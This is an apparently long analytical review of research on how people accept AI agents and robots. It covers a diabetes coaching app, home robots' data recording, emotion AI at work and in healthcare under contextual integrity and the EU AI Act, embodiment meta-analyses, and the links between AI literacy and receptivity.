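Some people accept encouragement and emotional support from an agent. *Acceptability of an Embodied Conversational Agent for Type 2 Diabetes Self-Management Education* (Baptista, Wadley and colleagues, 2020) studied an Australian phone app in which an animated woman called Laura talked to people with diabetes about their blood sugar, medicines, diet, exercise and foot care. Laura followed a script that the app adapted to recommendations from each person's doctor.

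After six months, 66 of the 93 people with access to the app answered a survey. Of these, 86% called Laura, the app's agent, helpful, 85% competent and 73% trustworthy, while 39% called her boring and 30% annoying. In interviews with 19 users, Laura was more acceptable as a friendly coach than as a health professional. One man preferred a neutral approach that "didn't try and lean on any perceptions of authority".

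This study could not measure whether acceptability depended on the agent's role, because it did not present Laura as a coach to some users and as a medical expert to others. Shu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Intelligence Applications in Health Care Populations*, therefore overstate its findings when they cite it as showing that acceptability increased when the agent was a supportive coach rather than an authoritative medical expert. The people interviewed were also unusually keen users, who had completed 36 sessions with Laura on average, compared with 18 for everyone who had the app. A proper test would introduce the same character as a coach to a random half of users and as a nurse to the rest, with identical advice.

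Even a coach can have some authority. One woman worried about staying within her limits, "knowing that I had to report to Laura", and 17% of survey respondents said talking to Laura made them feel guilty. Laura couldn't punish anyone, but some people evidently cared about disappointing her. This may help them look after their health or lead them to stop opening the app.

Users valued the emotional support as well as the reminders. A 66-year-old woman said, "I needed somebody just to be there". Of the 83 studies Shu and colleagues reviewed, 28 were about agents that provide companionship, mostly to older people, who were generally receptive. Acceptance of agents that help with physical exercise was more mixed, because some users found the technology complicated or impersonal. But only six of the studies were about physical health, so this is a rough comparison.

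Two differences may explain why people accepted Laura and companion robots while the American public refused to automate therapy and childcare. The people in these studies had volunteered to use an agent, while the survey included many who never would. The agents also mostly added to the care people already had. Laura's users kept their doctors, and a lonely person may compare a robot with having no company. Residents might feel differently if a care home bought the same robot and dismissed two of its carers.

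## Monitoring, stored data and remote human operators

Looking after people usually involves watching them. A hospital robot has to observe everyone who walks past to detect a visitor who looks confused. A device that reports falls has to look or listen all day, because a fall can happen at any time. Emotion AI, software that infers how people feel, can use tone of voice, facial expressions, wearable-device data, text and how someone uses a computer, according to UMSI News' *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024).

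Someone who rejects one of these agents may therefore like the help and object only to being watched. To separate the two reactions, a researcher could describe two hospital agents that both call a nurse, one when a patient says she is distressed and the other when it detects distress itself by monitoring her. The distress alert in Mathur and colleagues' survey always detected distress by itself, so the ratings can't show how many of the doubts about it were about monitoring.

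People may also react to how visible the sensors are, even though a hidden camera could record just as much as a visible one. *To Smile or Not to Smile*, a study of delivery robots, found that onlookers worried more about data storage when they could clearly see a camera in the robot's head.

### What people would let a home robot record

Mathur and colleagues asked their 200 participants what data they would let a socially intelligent robot in their home use and store. The robot was either autonomous or teleoperated, and the data was stored either locally or in the cloud. For each of the four combinations, participants could select one or more types of data (speech or video, either continuous or only from their interactions with the robot) or "none of the above".

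| Robot and storage | Speech during interaction | Continuous speech | Video during interaction | Continuous video | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, local | 76.5% | 23% | 63% | 19% | 15.5% |
| Autonomous, cloud | 68.5% | 9% | 46% | 6% | 28.5% |
| Teleoperated, local | 66% | 13.5% | 52% | 10% | 26.5% |
| Teleoperated, cloud | 61% | 6.5% | 42% | 4.5% | 36% |

The most accepted arrangement (76.5%) and the least accepted (4.5%) differ in all four features. The next table shows how much acceptance changes when only one feature changes, first from the most accepted arrangement and then averaged across the eight pairs that differ only in that feature.

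| Change | 76.5% falls to | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous sensing, instead of only during interaction | 23% | 48 points |
| Video, instead of speech | 63% | 10 points |
| Cloud storage, instead of local | 68.5% | 10 points |
| Teleoperated robot, instead of autonomous | 66% | 7 points |

Mathur and colleagues found that the timing of a robot's sensing of people matters far more than anything else they compared. They tested only this difference statistically, and it was significant in all eight pairs. The other three differences were smaller but went in the same direction in every pair.

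Cloud storage lowered acceptance by an average of 13 percentage points for the autonomous robot and 7 for the teleoperated one. Perhaps people who already expect a remote operator to see their data care less about where it goes afterwards. But acceptance of the teleoperated robot was also lower to begin with, which left less room for a drop.

These figures are percentages of all 200 participants, including those who left the question blank. Among only those who answered, 91% would let the autonomous robot with local storage use speech during interaction, and 95% would let the teleoperated robot with cloud storage do so. Leaving out the blanks would therefore make the more intrusive arrangement look slightly more popular.

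That would probably be a mistake, because most of the blanks seem to be refusals. The published counts imply that at most five people in each case gave an answer without selecting a speech option, so hardly any recorded answers can be "none of the above". Blanks also rose from 31 for the least intrusive case to 72 for the most intrusive, which would be odd if people had overlooked the question. If the blanks are refusals, about one in six participants would not let even an autonomous robot with local storage record anything, and more than a third would refuse a teleoperated robot with cloud storage.

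Before asking these questions, Mathur and colleagues asked participants an open question about their concerns. Only 16.5% mentioned data privacy, and 11.5% mentioned misuse of data, such as hacking. Yet in each of the four cases, at least 77% did not agree to continuous speech recording, so people can evidently have firm limits on data without naming privacy as a concern.

These limits seem to conflict with the popularity of the fall alert, since a device that senses people only while they interact with it would miss a parent who falls on the way to the bathroom. Participants may have liked the alert because they would receive it while their parents were monitored. Another possible explanation is that the data questions gave no reason for the recording. Someone may refuse to let a robot listen all day for no stated purpose but agree if it listens for falls.

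### Whether information goes where people expect

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum, holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting. A patient who tells her doctor about her depression has not given up her privacy, but the doctor would violate it by telling her employer. The theory describes a flow of information by five features, which the hospital distress alert can illustrate:

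- **Type of information:** the patient's emotional state.
- **Subject:** the patient.
- **Sender:** the system that detects the distress.
- **Recipient:** the care team.
- **Conditions:** for example, that the patient has consented and that the team will not pass the information on.

Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow of information into a violation. If the alert also went to the patient's insurer, many patients would rightly feel betrayed, even though the sensor and the information would be the same. The theory also explains why someone can consistently tell a nurse everything and her manager nothing.

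It is harder to apply when a setting has no established norms, as with a robot kept in someone's home. Existing norms can also be unfair. More than half of large American employers use emotion AI to infer their employees' internal states, according to UMSI News, but that does not mean workers accept it.

### Emotion sensing at work and in healthcare

Roemmich and Andalibi, in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, used contextual integrity to design a vignette experiment. They ran it in October 2021 with 300 people chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Participants imagined that their employer or healthcare provider used a computer program to detect their emotions from either their speech and writing or images of their face, for one of 14 purposes. Each participant rated all 56 combinations of setting, data type and purpose from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100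 (very comfortable).

The researchers kept the conditions constant by asking participants to assume that they had consented, and that the employer or provider would keep the information indefinitely but not share it unless the vignette said otherwise.

Comfort averaged 32.5 at work and 49.7 in healthcare, a medium-sized difference (d of about 0.5). A separate sample of 385 people of colour, people with experience of mental illness, and people of minority genders gave almost identical averages. The table shows the first sample's averages and the estimated effects of seven of the purposes.

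| Purpose | Work | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting who is at risk of harming others | 38 | 52 |
| Detecting who is at risk of harming themselves | 34 | 52 |
| Developing a program that provides therapy | 33 | 44 |
| Diagnosing neurological disorders earlier | 32 | 54 |
| Alerting the employer or provider when someone may need support | 32 | 48 |
| Assessing work performance or overall health | 30 | 50 |
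| Inferring each person's mental health | 28 | 47 |

Participants were less comfortable with the most acceptable of the 14 purposes at work (38) than with the least acceptable one in healthcare (44), so setting mattered more than purpose in this experiment. But many of the purposes implied some benefit, and the gaps between them would probably have been wider if the list had included selling the data to advertisers.

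Roemmich and Andalibi argue that contextual integrity should include purpose as a sixth feature, because people's comfort changed with the purpose while the other features stayed the same. A defender of the theory could instead treat purpose as one of the conditions, such as "only for treatment". Either way, a survey on emotion sensing that gives no purpose leaves out something people care about.

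The kind of data mattered less. Participants were more comfortable when the program analysed their speech or writing instead of their face, by about three points at work and four in healthcare.

Trust in the institution was more important. A participant who scored 30 points higher on trust in how employers handle sensitive information was about 16 points more comfortable with emotion sensing at work. That is nearly as large as the difference in comfort between work and healthcare, so people may be more comfortable in healthcare partly because they trust their providers more, although the link between trust and comfort is only a correlation.

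Roemmich and Andalibi also conclude that people judge emotion sensing more negatively in healthcare than at work, but participants' average ratings contradict this. Those ratings are a better guide, because the conclusion rests on the model's predictions for an imaginary person who has, among other things, no trust at all in the institution.

A newer study by Andalibi and Ingber asked nearly 600 Americans about emotion AI in 11 contexts, including healthcare, education, workplaces, job interviews, cars, children's toys and border control. People were most comfortable with it in healthcare, but their comfort was low in every context, according to UMSI News' *Feeling unheard* (2025). They were especially uneasy about its use in social media, job interviews and consumer research. They were somewhat more comfortable with AI that detects happiness or surprise. This complicates the use of agents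 meant to help, which mostly look for distress, confusion or overwork.

*Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* analyses what 395 participants wrote in Roemmich and Andalibi's survey. Some thought emotion AI could improve diagnoses or help patients disclose problems they find hard to talk about. Others feared that providers would trust the software's output over what the patient says. A patient who says she is fine might then have to dispute the software's label of depression.

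In a companion study of the answers about work, participants expected to respond to monitoring by displaying the emotions their employer wanted, or by quitting. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, describe the technology as a surveillance tool that can enforce such displays, for example by checking that a sad worker smiles. If workers fake their smiles, the employer gets less accurate information and the workers have an extra task. More accurate software might detect the faking, but it would also be more intrusive.

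### A stranger at the controls

A teleoperated robot lets a human operator see and hear what happens around it. The operator might be reassuring, because someone can notice mistakes, use common sense and take responsibility. In polls about healthcare and customer service, many people wanted this kind of human involvement. But the operator is also a stranger who may see an unmade bed, overhear a quarrel or watch someone struggle to get dressed.

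In Mathur and colleagues' survey, the disadvantages of a remote operator seem to have outweighed the advantages. Participants were less willing to share data with a teleoperated robot in every comparison, and it generally received the lowest scenario ratings of the three agent types. One participant wrote that "human controlled robots inside homes are a bit of scary thing" and would not consent to such access. The same person thought much of this applied to autonomous AI too, so they were not objecting only to the operator.

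Two features of the survey may have made operators less appealing. The instruction to assume human-level performance removed a major reason for wanting a human in control. Participants read that the operator would see the data, but read nothing about whether a company's staff might look at an autonomous robot's recordings, so some may have assumed that nobody would.

The norms for visitors to a home don't transfer easily to the remote operators of robots. People already let cleaners and care workers into their homes, so they don't always object to strangers seeing how they live. But they can see a care worker, usually know the worker's name, and know that the worker leaves at the end of the visit. A robot's operator may be in another country, as in the example Mathur and colleagues gave their participants, and the householder may not know who is watching or when.

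Companies could make the operator more like a visitor by having the robot show the operator's name and face and letting the householder accept or refuse each connection. An experiment could compare this arrangement with an unnamed operator who can connect at any time. It could also vary whether the operator is a nurse the family knows, and whether the robot works alone and calls a person only in an emergency. These changes should increase acceptance a lot if people mainly dislike being watched by a stranger, but make little difference if they dislike having a robot in the house.

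The purpose of the recordings also matters. Mathur and colleagues note that developers collect demonstrations from teleoperated robots to train new ones. Someone might let a remote operator see her kitchen so the robot can unload the dishwasher, but refuse to let the company keep the video for training.

### The European ban on reading emotions at work and school

European Union law restricts emotion sensing according to where it is used. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", unless the system is intended for "medical or safety reasons". The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August that year. A year after it took effect, no authority had announced that it was enforcing any of the Act's prohibitions, according to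 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an online guide to the law, still lists the emotion ban.

Lawmakers raised two main objections to emotion-recognising AI in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems*. The first is that the technology is unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies. The second is that intrusive systems could lead to unfair treatment at work and in education, where power is imbalanced.

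The medical exception can be better defended by how the information is used. A hospital collects information about patients to treat them, whereas an employer could use signs of anxiety to decide whom to promote. This kind of distinction is part of contextual integrity. Unreliability alone can't justify treating hospitals differently, because a program that misreads an employee's face may misread a patient's too. Hospitals also have an imbalance of power, because patients depend on their doctors.

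The rule would affect the agents in Mathur and colleagues' survey in different ways. A hospital's distress alert for patients should qualify for the medical exception. If the hospital used the same software to track its nurses' moods, it would need a medical or safety reason, because the ward is their workplace. A device that only detects falls is not covered, since a fall is not an emotion. An agent that detects when a user is overwhelmed and suggests breaks would probably be legal if she bought it for herself, but her employer might break the law by installing it on her office computer.

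Consent would not make the employer's system legal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* lists the conditions under which the ban applies, and lack of consent is not among them. This is sensible, because an employee may agree only to avoid annoying her manager. Participants in Roemmich and Andalibi's experiment assumed they had consented and were still uncomfortable with emotion sensing at work.

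The European ban on emotion AI only partly matches public opinion. It applies only in workplaces and schools, but Americans in Andalibi and Ingber's study were also uneasy about emotion AI in consumer research, social media and children's toys. The ban could therefore cover a talking toy that infers a child's mood in the classroom but not the same toy at home, where it may pick up much more.

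## Chatbot or robot: how much a physical body matters

A company could put the same software in a talking toy and a tablet app. If parents accepted the app but refused the toy, the toy's body would seem to be the reason. However, researchers who study how much a body matters often ask different questions.

Suppose a hospital wants a machine that asks patients about their pain. It could use a robot at the bedside or a chatbot on the patient's phone. A robot could stand in the room or appear on a screen, and it could have a human face or look like a box on wheels. The hospital could also keep the same machine and change only whether the patient leaflet calls it a "robot" or an "algorithm".

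People may react differently to each choice, so each needs its own comparison. One patient might like the box but dislike the face. Another, who has only seen robots in films, might dread the "robot" mentioned in the leaflet, then be relieved to see a small plastic machine.

### Meta-analyses that seem to disagree

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people. Overall, consumers reacted slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (d = −0.21). They reacted much less favourably to robots (−0.83) than to AI assistants (−0.22) or algorithms (−0.24).

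*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* seems to contradict this. In that meta-analysis, AI appreciation was stronger for robots, which people can touch, than for algorithms.

*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis that Miederer and colleagues later extended, covers 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of customers. Customers' reactions were 0.34 standard deviations worse for robots than for human staff, 0.25 worse for chatbots and 0.21 worse for algorithms (converted from the published correlations to Cohen's d). The difference between robots and chatbots could be due to chance (p = 0.157), but the difference between robots and algorithms was statistically significant (p = 0.044).

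*Physically Present or Virtually Represented* compares robots in the room with robots on a screen or in virtual reality. Across 30 studies with 1,944 participants, physical presence had no significant overall effect on acceptance (average effect 0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.16). The published summary calls these figures r², but a square can't be negative, so they are presumably correlations. If so, the interval rules out an average effect larger than a d of about 0.3. Results varied considerably across studies, and neither the kind of display nor the field of use explained the variation. Physical presence may therefore increase acceptance in some situations and reduce it in others.

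### What could explain the conflict

The very negative figure for robots in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis comes from only 13 of the 440 effect sizes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to −0.5, so robots probably did worse in these experiments, but a few unusual results could have exaggerated the difference. Gelbrich and colleagues had 264 effect sizes for robots, and their estimate of the disadvantage is less than half as large.

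The two teams also sorted the machines differently. Zehnle and colleagues grouped them by label, such as "robot" or "algorithm", and about 90% of their effect sizes come from experiments that described the AI only in text. Much of their comparison may therefore be between responses to different words, not different machines. Gelbrich and colleagues' coders used definitions instead of labels, and counted an agent as a robot only if it was a physical machine that interacts with customers through sensors or moving parts. In about 30% of their studies, customers dealt with an agent instead of imagining one.

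Another possible explanation is that the teams combined different outcomes. The table shows how each kind of agent compared with human staff in Gelbrich and colleagues' analysis, with effect sizes again converted to Cohen's d.

| Customers' reaction | Robot | Chatbot | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent seems humanlike | −1.66 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Agent seems warm | −0.83 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| Agent seems competent | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
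| Opinion of the company | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Intentions towards the company, such as buying | −0.35 | −0.17 | −0.12 |

Robots did detectably worse than both chatbots and algorithms only on humanlikeness and warmth. Customers did not behave detectably differently towards robots than towards people, though only 16 of the 264 robot results measured behaviour. A meta-analysis of studies that ask mostly about warmth will therefore make robots look worse than one of studies that ask mostly about the company. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, emotional reactions to AI were also more negative (−0.31) than judgements about matters such as how well it performs (−0.11).

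The robot result in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* may be compatible with the other results because it concerns AI appreciation, which depends on the task. People could react especially strongly to robots, welcoming a capable one that moves boxes but feeling uncomfortable with one that comforts them. Nobody has shown that this explains the conflict, but researchers could test it by comparing robots with algorithms separately for personal and impersonal tasks.

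Part of the apparent effect of a body could also come from the design of the experiments. In both Zehnle and colleagues' and Qin and colleagues' analyses, AI was rated more favorably when different people judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both. This would distort the comparison between robots and algorithms if robot studies used one design more often than algorithm studies did.

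Robots and algorithms also tend to do different jobs in these studies. A robot might serve coffee while an algorithm decides who gets a loan. Statistical adjustment can account for some of this difference, but giving several machines the same job is a better test.

### Experiments that keep the job the same

The most closely matched comparison comes from two German rehabilitation clinics. In *Multimodal Assistance in Rehabilitation* (2026), an assistant read health questionnaires aloud to patients, explained the questions and offered encouragement. The assistant was Furhat (a robot with an animated face), a lifelike animated woman on a tablet, or only a voice. The robot and the animated woman had similar voices and wore the clinic's uniform with a name tag.

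At the outpatient clinic, 102 patients each used one of the three assistants and also completed the questionnaire on a tablet without help. They rated the overall experience about equally for all three assistants but preferred using the tablet without one. With about 34 patients per assistant, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so they may have missed a modest effect of having a physical body.

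At the inpatient clinic, patients usually answered the questions on a PC, in groups of up to six. They rated this 4.97 out of 7, compared with 5.91 for the robot and 5.85 for the animated woman. The robot and the animated woman again scored about the same, but this time both scored higher than the usual method. However, the researchers did not assign patients to the PC group at random, and patients who used the robot or the animated woman had an individual session in their own room, which they may have liked regardless of the assistant.

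The assistant's form may have affected trust. Outpatients' average trust was 5.67 for the voice, 5.14 for the animated woman and 4.67 for the robot. The gap between the voice and the robot is about 0.7 standard deviations. However, the effect of form was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for how much each patient trusted the tablet alone. At the other clinic, the robot had the highest average trust, by a negligible margin.

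A robot can also be more trouble to use. In *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children*, Frenkel, Kirst and colleagues (2025) showed 123 adults two videos of similar training. In one, the humanoid robot Pepper guided a child through games on its built-in screen. One game taught the child to recognise emotions, and another made the child lose repeatedly while Pepper suggested calming breathing exercises. In the other video, an animated character did the same on a tablet.

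The viewers were autistic adults, autism professionals and caregivers of autistic children. Their average acceptance was 61.6 out of 100 for the robot and 71.2 for the tablet, a Cohen's d of about 0.3. They rated the two about equally for enjoyment, but 32% worried about the effort of using the robot in therapy, compared with about 4% for the tablet. The robot's disadvantage may therefore be largely practical. In a direct comparison, 35% preferred the tablet, about 25% preferred the robot, 33% supported both and about 7% rejected both. The study did not include autistic children, who would be the ones spending time with Pepper.

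The robot did better in a longer experiment, although the experiment measured behaviour instead of acceptance. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, had 26 students do daily exercises at home for about two weeks. Fourteen used Blossom, a small, crochet-covered robot that moved its head as it spoke, and twelve used a chatbot. GPT-3.5 wrote the messages for both.

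The researchers measured the share of each student's replies that revealed intimate opinions, judgements or emotions. Between the first day and the last, the average share rose from 27% to 42% with the robot and fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. The share of replies that showed active engagement with the exercises also rose slightly with the robot, from 84% to 90%, and fell with the chatbot, from 79% to 69%.

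These results may not be due to the body alone. Only the robot group received a speaker, which the robot used to read its messages aloud, so students may have responded to the voice. The groups were also tiny, and the researchers excluded applicants with more severe symptoms of depression. An earlier report from the same project, *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2024), included a third group that used ordinary worksheets. Anxiety fell significantly during sessions on more days in the robot group than in the chatbot or worksheet groups.

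### How human a machine should seem

The best degree of human likeness might depend on the job. Schreibelmayr and Mara tested this with their five robot voices. One was a recording of a professional speaker with her breathing sounds removed, two were ordinary synthetic voices, and two were synthetic voices altered to sound metallic or cartoonish. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would agree with using the robot in each of six areas.

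| Use | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| Information and navigation | 4.07 |
| Business and finance | 3.46 |
| Entertainment | 3.10 |
| Customer service | 2.84 |
| Care | 1.98 |
| Companionship | 1.68 |

For all six uses, participants who thought the voice sounded more human were more willing to accept the robot. The correlation was lowest for navigation (0.22) and highest for care (0.39), but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the strength of the correlation depends on the use.

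The evidence on appearance is less consistent. Schreibelmayr and Mara describe an experiment in which people chose among pictures of robots. They preferred more humanlike robots for social jobs and less humanlike ones for industrial work, and had no clear preference for service jobs. In another study, people rated very humanlike robots more negatively than mechanical-looking ones in several contexts.

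Whether an agent is a chatbot or a robot may matter more than the job it does. Gelbrich and colleagues found that a humanlike appearance reduced robots' disadvantage compared with human staff but increased that of chatbots. Making a robot three points more humanlike on a nine-point scale would remove roughly half of the average robot's disadvantage. For chatbots, a moderately humanlike figure, such as a cartoon person, did worse than a simple icon. The researchers suggest that such a figure distracts from the conversation. Unlike a robot, which must have some physical appearance, a chatbot needs no figure at all. However, these findings come from comparing different studies, and the more humanlike robots may also have been better machines.

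Some researchers worry about the "uncanny valley", the idea that people find machines eerie when they seem almost but not quite human. Schreibelmayr and Mara found no sign of it in voices, as the recorded human voice was the least eerie and the metallic voice the most. Gelbrich and colleagues found none for robots either, but few of the robots in their studies may have looked human enough to test the idea.

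### Does the situation matter more than the body?

In the survey by Mathur and colleagues, average willingness to use an agent differed by up to 0.19 between services and by up to 0.075 between agent types. It is tempting to conclude that context matters more than embodiment. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The comparison between the two ranges is fair.
2. Imagined robots are a good substitute for real ones.
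3. The agents do the same job.
4. Acceptance is the right outcome to measure.

### Comparing the ranges

One objection to the first premise is that researchers can widen either range by choosing more extreme examples. The two ranges are almost equal in Zehnle and colleagues' data, which cover far more situations than Mathur and colleagues' survey.

| | Types of AI | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Least negative group | −0.17 (AI systems) | −0.12 (operations and management) |
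| Most negative group | −0.83 (robots) | −0.80 (transportation) |
| Range | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Range without the most negative group | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The most negative groups are small, with 13 effect sizes for robots and only 7 for transportation. Without them, the range is much wider across domains than across physical forms. But that comparison isn't fair either, because it leaves out robots, the group with the clearest physical body.

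It is better to weight each group by its number of effect sizes. The group averages then have a standard deviation of 0.11 for types of AI and 0.12 for domains, which is practically the same. Both are small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.5 between the true effects in individual comparisons. Someone who knows only that an AI is a robot, or only that it works in healthcare, can therefore predict little about how people will react to it.

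Comparing domains understates how much the situation matters, because a single domain covers very different situations. "Healthcare" includes both booking appointments and providing therapy, which people judge very differently. Schreibelmayr and Mara's six uses are more specific, and acceptance varied by 2.4 points out of a possible 4 between them. However, "robot" is also a broad category, which can include both a vacuum cleaner and a humanoid nurse.

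In Mathur and colleagues' own survey, the result doesn't depend on the most extreme services. The four services differ from one another by 0.10 on average. The chatbot and the autonomous robot, which differ in having a body but not in having a human operator, are 0.04 apart. The situation still mattered more than having a body, at least for these four services and the robots pictured. The researchers chose robots that looked competent and not like toys, and a wider selection might have produced larger differences.

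### Imagined and real robots

Most participants in that survey had never used a robot. People looking at a picture of a robot can easily overlook that a real one can block a doorway or frighten a dog. When Mathur and colleagues asked about concerns, only 4 of the 200 participants mentioned discomfort with physical robots or a possible physical malfunction.

Reactions to a body can also change over time. In Kian and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the two groups' shares of intimate replies grew from 7 percentage points on the first day to 30 on the last. A survey before the experiment would have missed nearly all of this.

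The 30-study meta-analysis gives the survey some support, since it found no significant overall difference between robots in the room and robots on a screen. People's reactions to a robot they can't touch may therefore be a reasonable guide to their reactions to a real one. But someone who watches or talks to a robot on a screen learns much more about it than someone who sees a photograph and reads one sentence.

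Some evidence suggests that the setting also matters for physical robots. Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano (2026), in *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head*, ran a talking robot head for several days at each of three places: a tourist office, a city library and a building authority. Users at all three generally found it fairly useful and easy to use, but people were less willing to interact with it at the building authority, perhaps because those with planning questions were less inclined to chat. The study had no chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether the place mattered more than the body.

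Real robots also make mistakes, which the survey told participants to ignore. One in five users of the robot head found its answers too slow. In Paris, ARI's ratings were much higher when the same body ran better software. Poor performance may therefore explain more of the difference between people's responses to real and imagined robots than physical presence does.

### Jobs that only a body can do

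The third premise is the weakest. *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) treats a robot as an embodied agent that can change the physical state of the world. A robot may be able to lift a patient who can't get out of bed by herself. A chatbot can only tell her how to get up, so it can't replace the robot even if she likes it.

The robots in Mathur and colleagues' scenarios had almost nothing physical to do. A robot that finds a parent on the floor could bring her a phone or a blanket, but the robot in the survey only sent an alert. The chatbot on a home device also sent an alert, so people had little reason to want a large robot in the house. The hospital guide was a partial exception, because the robots could approach a lost visitor.

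Robots seem to do better when their bodies are useful. Gelbrich and colleagues estimate that robots' disadvantage compared with human staff is about half its usual size for quick, repetitive work, such as bringing luggage to hotel rooms.

The claim can reasonably be limited to jobs that both chatbots and robots can do, but this excludes many of the jobs for which people might want a robot. For lifting, the relevant alternatives to a robot are a nurse or a hoist. An experiment could describe a patient who needs help getting out of bed and offer her a lifting robot, a hoist operated by a nurse, or two nurses.

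Giving an agent a body can also change its role and the stakes. A chatbot can cause serious harm by giving bad advice, but a robot that lifts people could injure them by dropping them. For lifting, it makes little sense to ask whether the body or the situation matters more, because an agent without a body couldn't do the task.

Even when a job needs no body, the effect of having one can depend on the circumstances. Gelbrich and colleagues estimated that customers preferred chatbots to human staff in embarrassing encounters (d of about 0.6), but embarrassment did not detectably make customers more favourable to robots. They suggest that customers who meet a robot may still feel embarrassed in front of people nearby. The result for robots seems to conflict with Santini and colleagues' finding that robots did about as well as people in embarrassing encounters. The explanation may be that Santini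 and colleagues counted chatbots as robots.

### Acceptance and what the agent achieves

A body could affect how well an agent works without affecting how acceptable people find it. In Kian and colleagues' study of therapy exercises, students opened up more to the robot over time. A clinic that chose the chatbot because it did slightly better in a survey might be choosing the less effective treatment.

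But a robot can't help people who refuse to have it at home. The students in Kian and colleagues' study had volunteered and received a $150 gift card, and the exercises were compulsory for the first eight days. Their replies therefore don't show whether they would have chosen the robot or kept using it without payment. Acceptance is the right outcome for predicting whether people will agree to try an agent, but a clinic choosing between two agents also needs to know which one helps more.

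A student who confides more in a robot may benefit from the exercise, but she also gives more sensitive information to whoever stores the conversation. A clinic could offer the robot with local storage and a microphone that works only during the exercise. It could then measure how many patients take the robot home and how they are doing a few months later.

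## How far survey answers carry over to other people and to actual use

Most research on acceptance relies only on people's answers rather than on measures of use, such as how many patients take home a therapy robot that their clinic lends out. These answers can mislead because the respondents may differ from the people who will meet the agent, and because people don't always do what they tell a researcher they would do.

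### People who say they understand AI

Mathur and colleagues measured AI literacy by asking participants how far they agreed with seven statements about themselves, for example that they can choose the right AI product for a task and that they know the limitations of AI agents. The table shows average ratings across all twelve scenarios for the 200 participants, split into four groups by AI literacy score.

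| Self-rated AI literacy | People | Would seek | Would avoid | Glad for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 53 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Second lowest | 49 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Second highest | 57 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Highest | 41 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.89 |

Willingness to seek out the services differs by 0.27 between the lowest and highest groups, and by 0.19 between the least and most wanted services. But the first gap depends on how the researchers grouped people, and the second on which services they chose. Comparing the top and bottom tenths of participants, instead of the top and bottom quarters, would probably have widened the first gap.

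Comparing all the groups is fairer than comparing only the extremes. The published averages imply that literacy group accounts for about 9% of the variation in individual answers, and the service for about 5%. Literacy was therefore the better predictor, at least for these four services. But people who rate their literacy highly may differ from the rest in many other ways, and any of these could explain their willingness. Differences between people can't explain why one service scored higher than another, because the same people rated every service.

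One such difference is experience. Each extra point of literacy on a five-point scale was associated with 0.146 higher willingness, or 0.103 after the researchers accounted for how often people used chatbots and robots. Experience explains less than half of the link between literacy and willingness. A habit of agreeing with every statement doesn't explain the link, because people with that habit would also have agreed that they would avoid the services.

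Enthusiasm may be a better explanation. Someone who loves gadgets probably tries many AI products, feels skilled with them and wants more. Their AI literacy score would then reflect their enthusiasm as much as their knowledge.

The figures also suggest that frequent users were more willing to seek out the services. Since the sample was unusually familiar with chatbots, the survey probably overstates how willing Americans in general would be. The published results by literacy average all the services together, so it is unclear whether a more typical sample would also rank them differently.

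Belief that current AI has social intelligence predicted willingness slightly better than literacy did (a rank correlation of 0.40 against 0.37). Most of the difference in willingness comes from people with extreme views. The 153 participants who chose neither "strongly" option had group averages between 0.51 and 0.59, a much narrower range than the gap between those who strongly disagreed and those who strongly agreed. Those who strongly disagreed were the only group that leaned towards avoiding the services, with an average of 0.60. Some people may choose the ends of every scale. Those who strongly denied that AI understands people may also have been unable to imagine an agent that performs as well as a human, as the survey asked them to.

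### Knowledge tests give the opposite result

In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, mostly found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. The paper also reports two surveys in which most respondents expected the opposite. Of 301 people surveyed online, 64% predicted that those who know more about AI would want it more, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at knowledgeable customers.

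In six of these studies, participants took a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions about AI. Students with lower scores were more willing to let a chatbot help write their assignments. In a sample of 401 online workers, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. Among 1,006 Americans, those with lower scores more strongly preferred AI to a human for tasks such as designing a business plan or making up a funny story.

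The size of the effect varied. In the sample of 1,006 Americans, people who scored one standard deviation lower rated their preference for AI about 0.46 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. When Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 other people about AI products in general, the corresponding difference was about 0.09 points.

People with lower scores were more receptive to AI even though they considered it less capable and feared it more. The researchers think this is because AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who has never heard of training data, for example, may feel awe when a machine writes a love poem.

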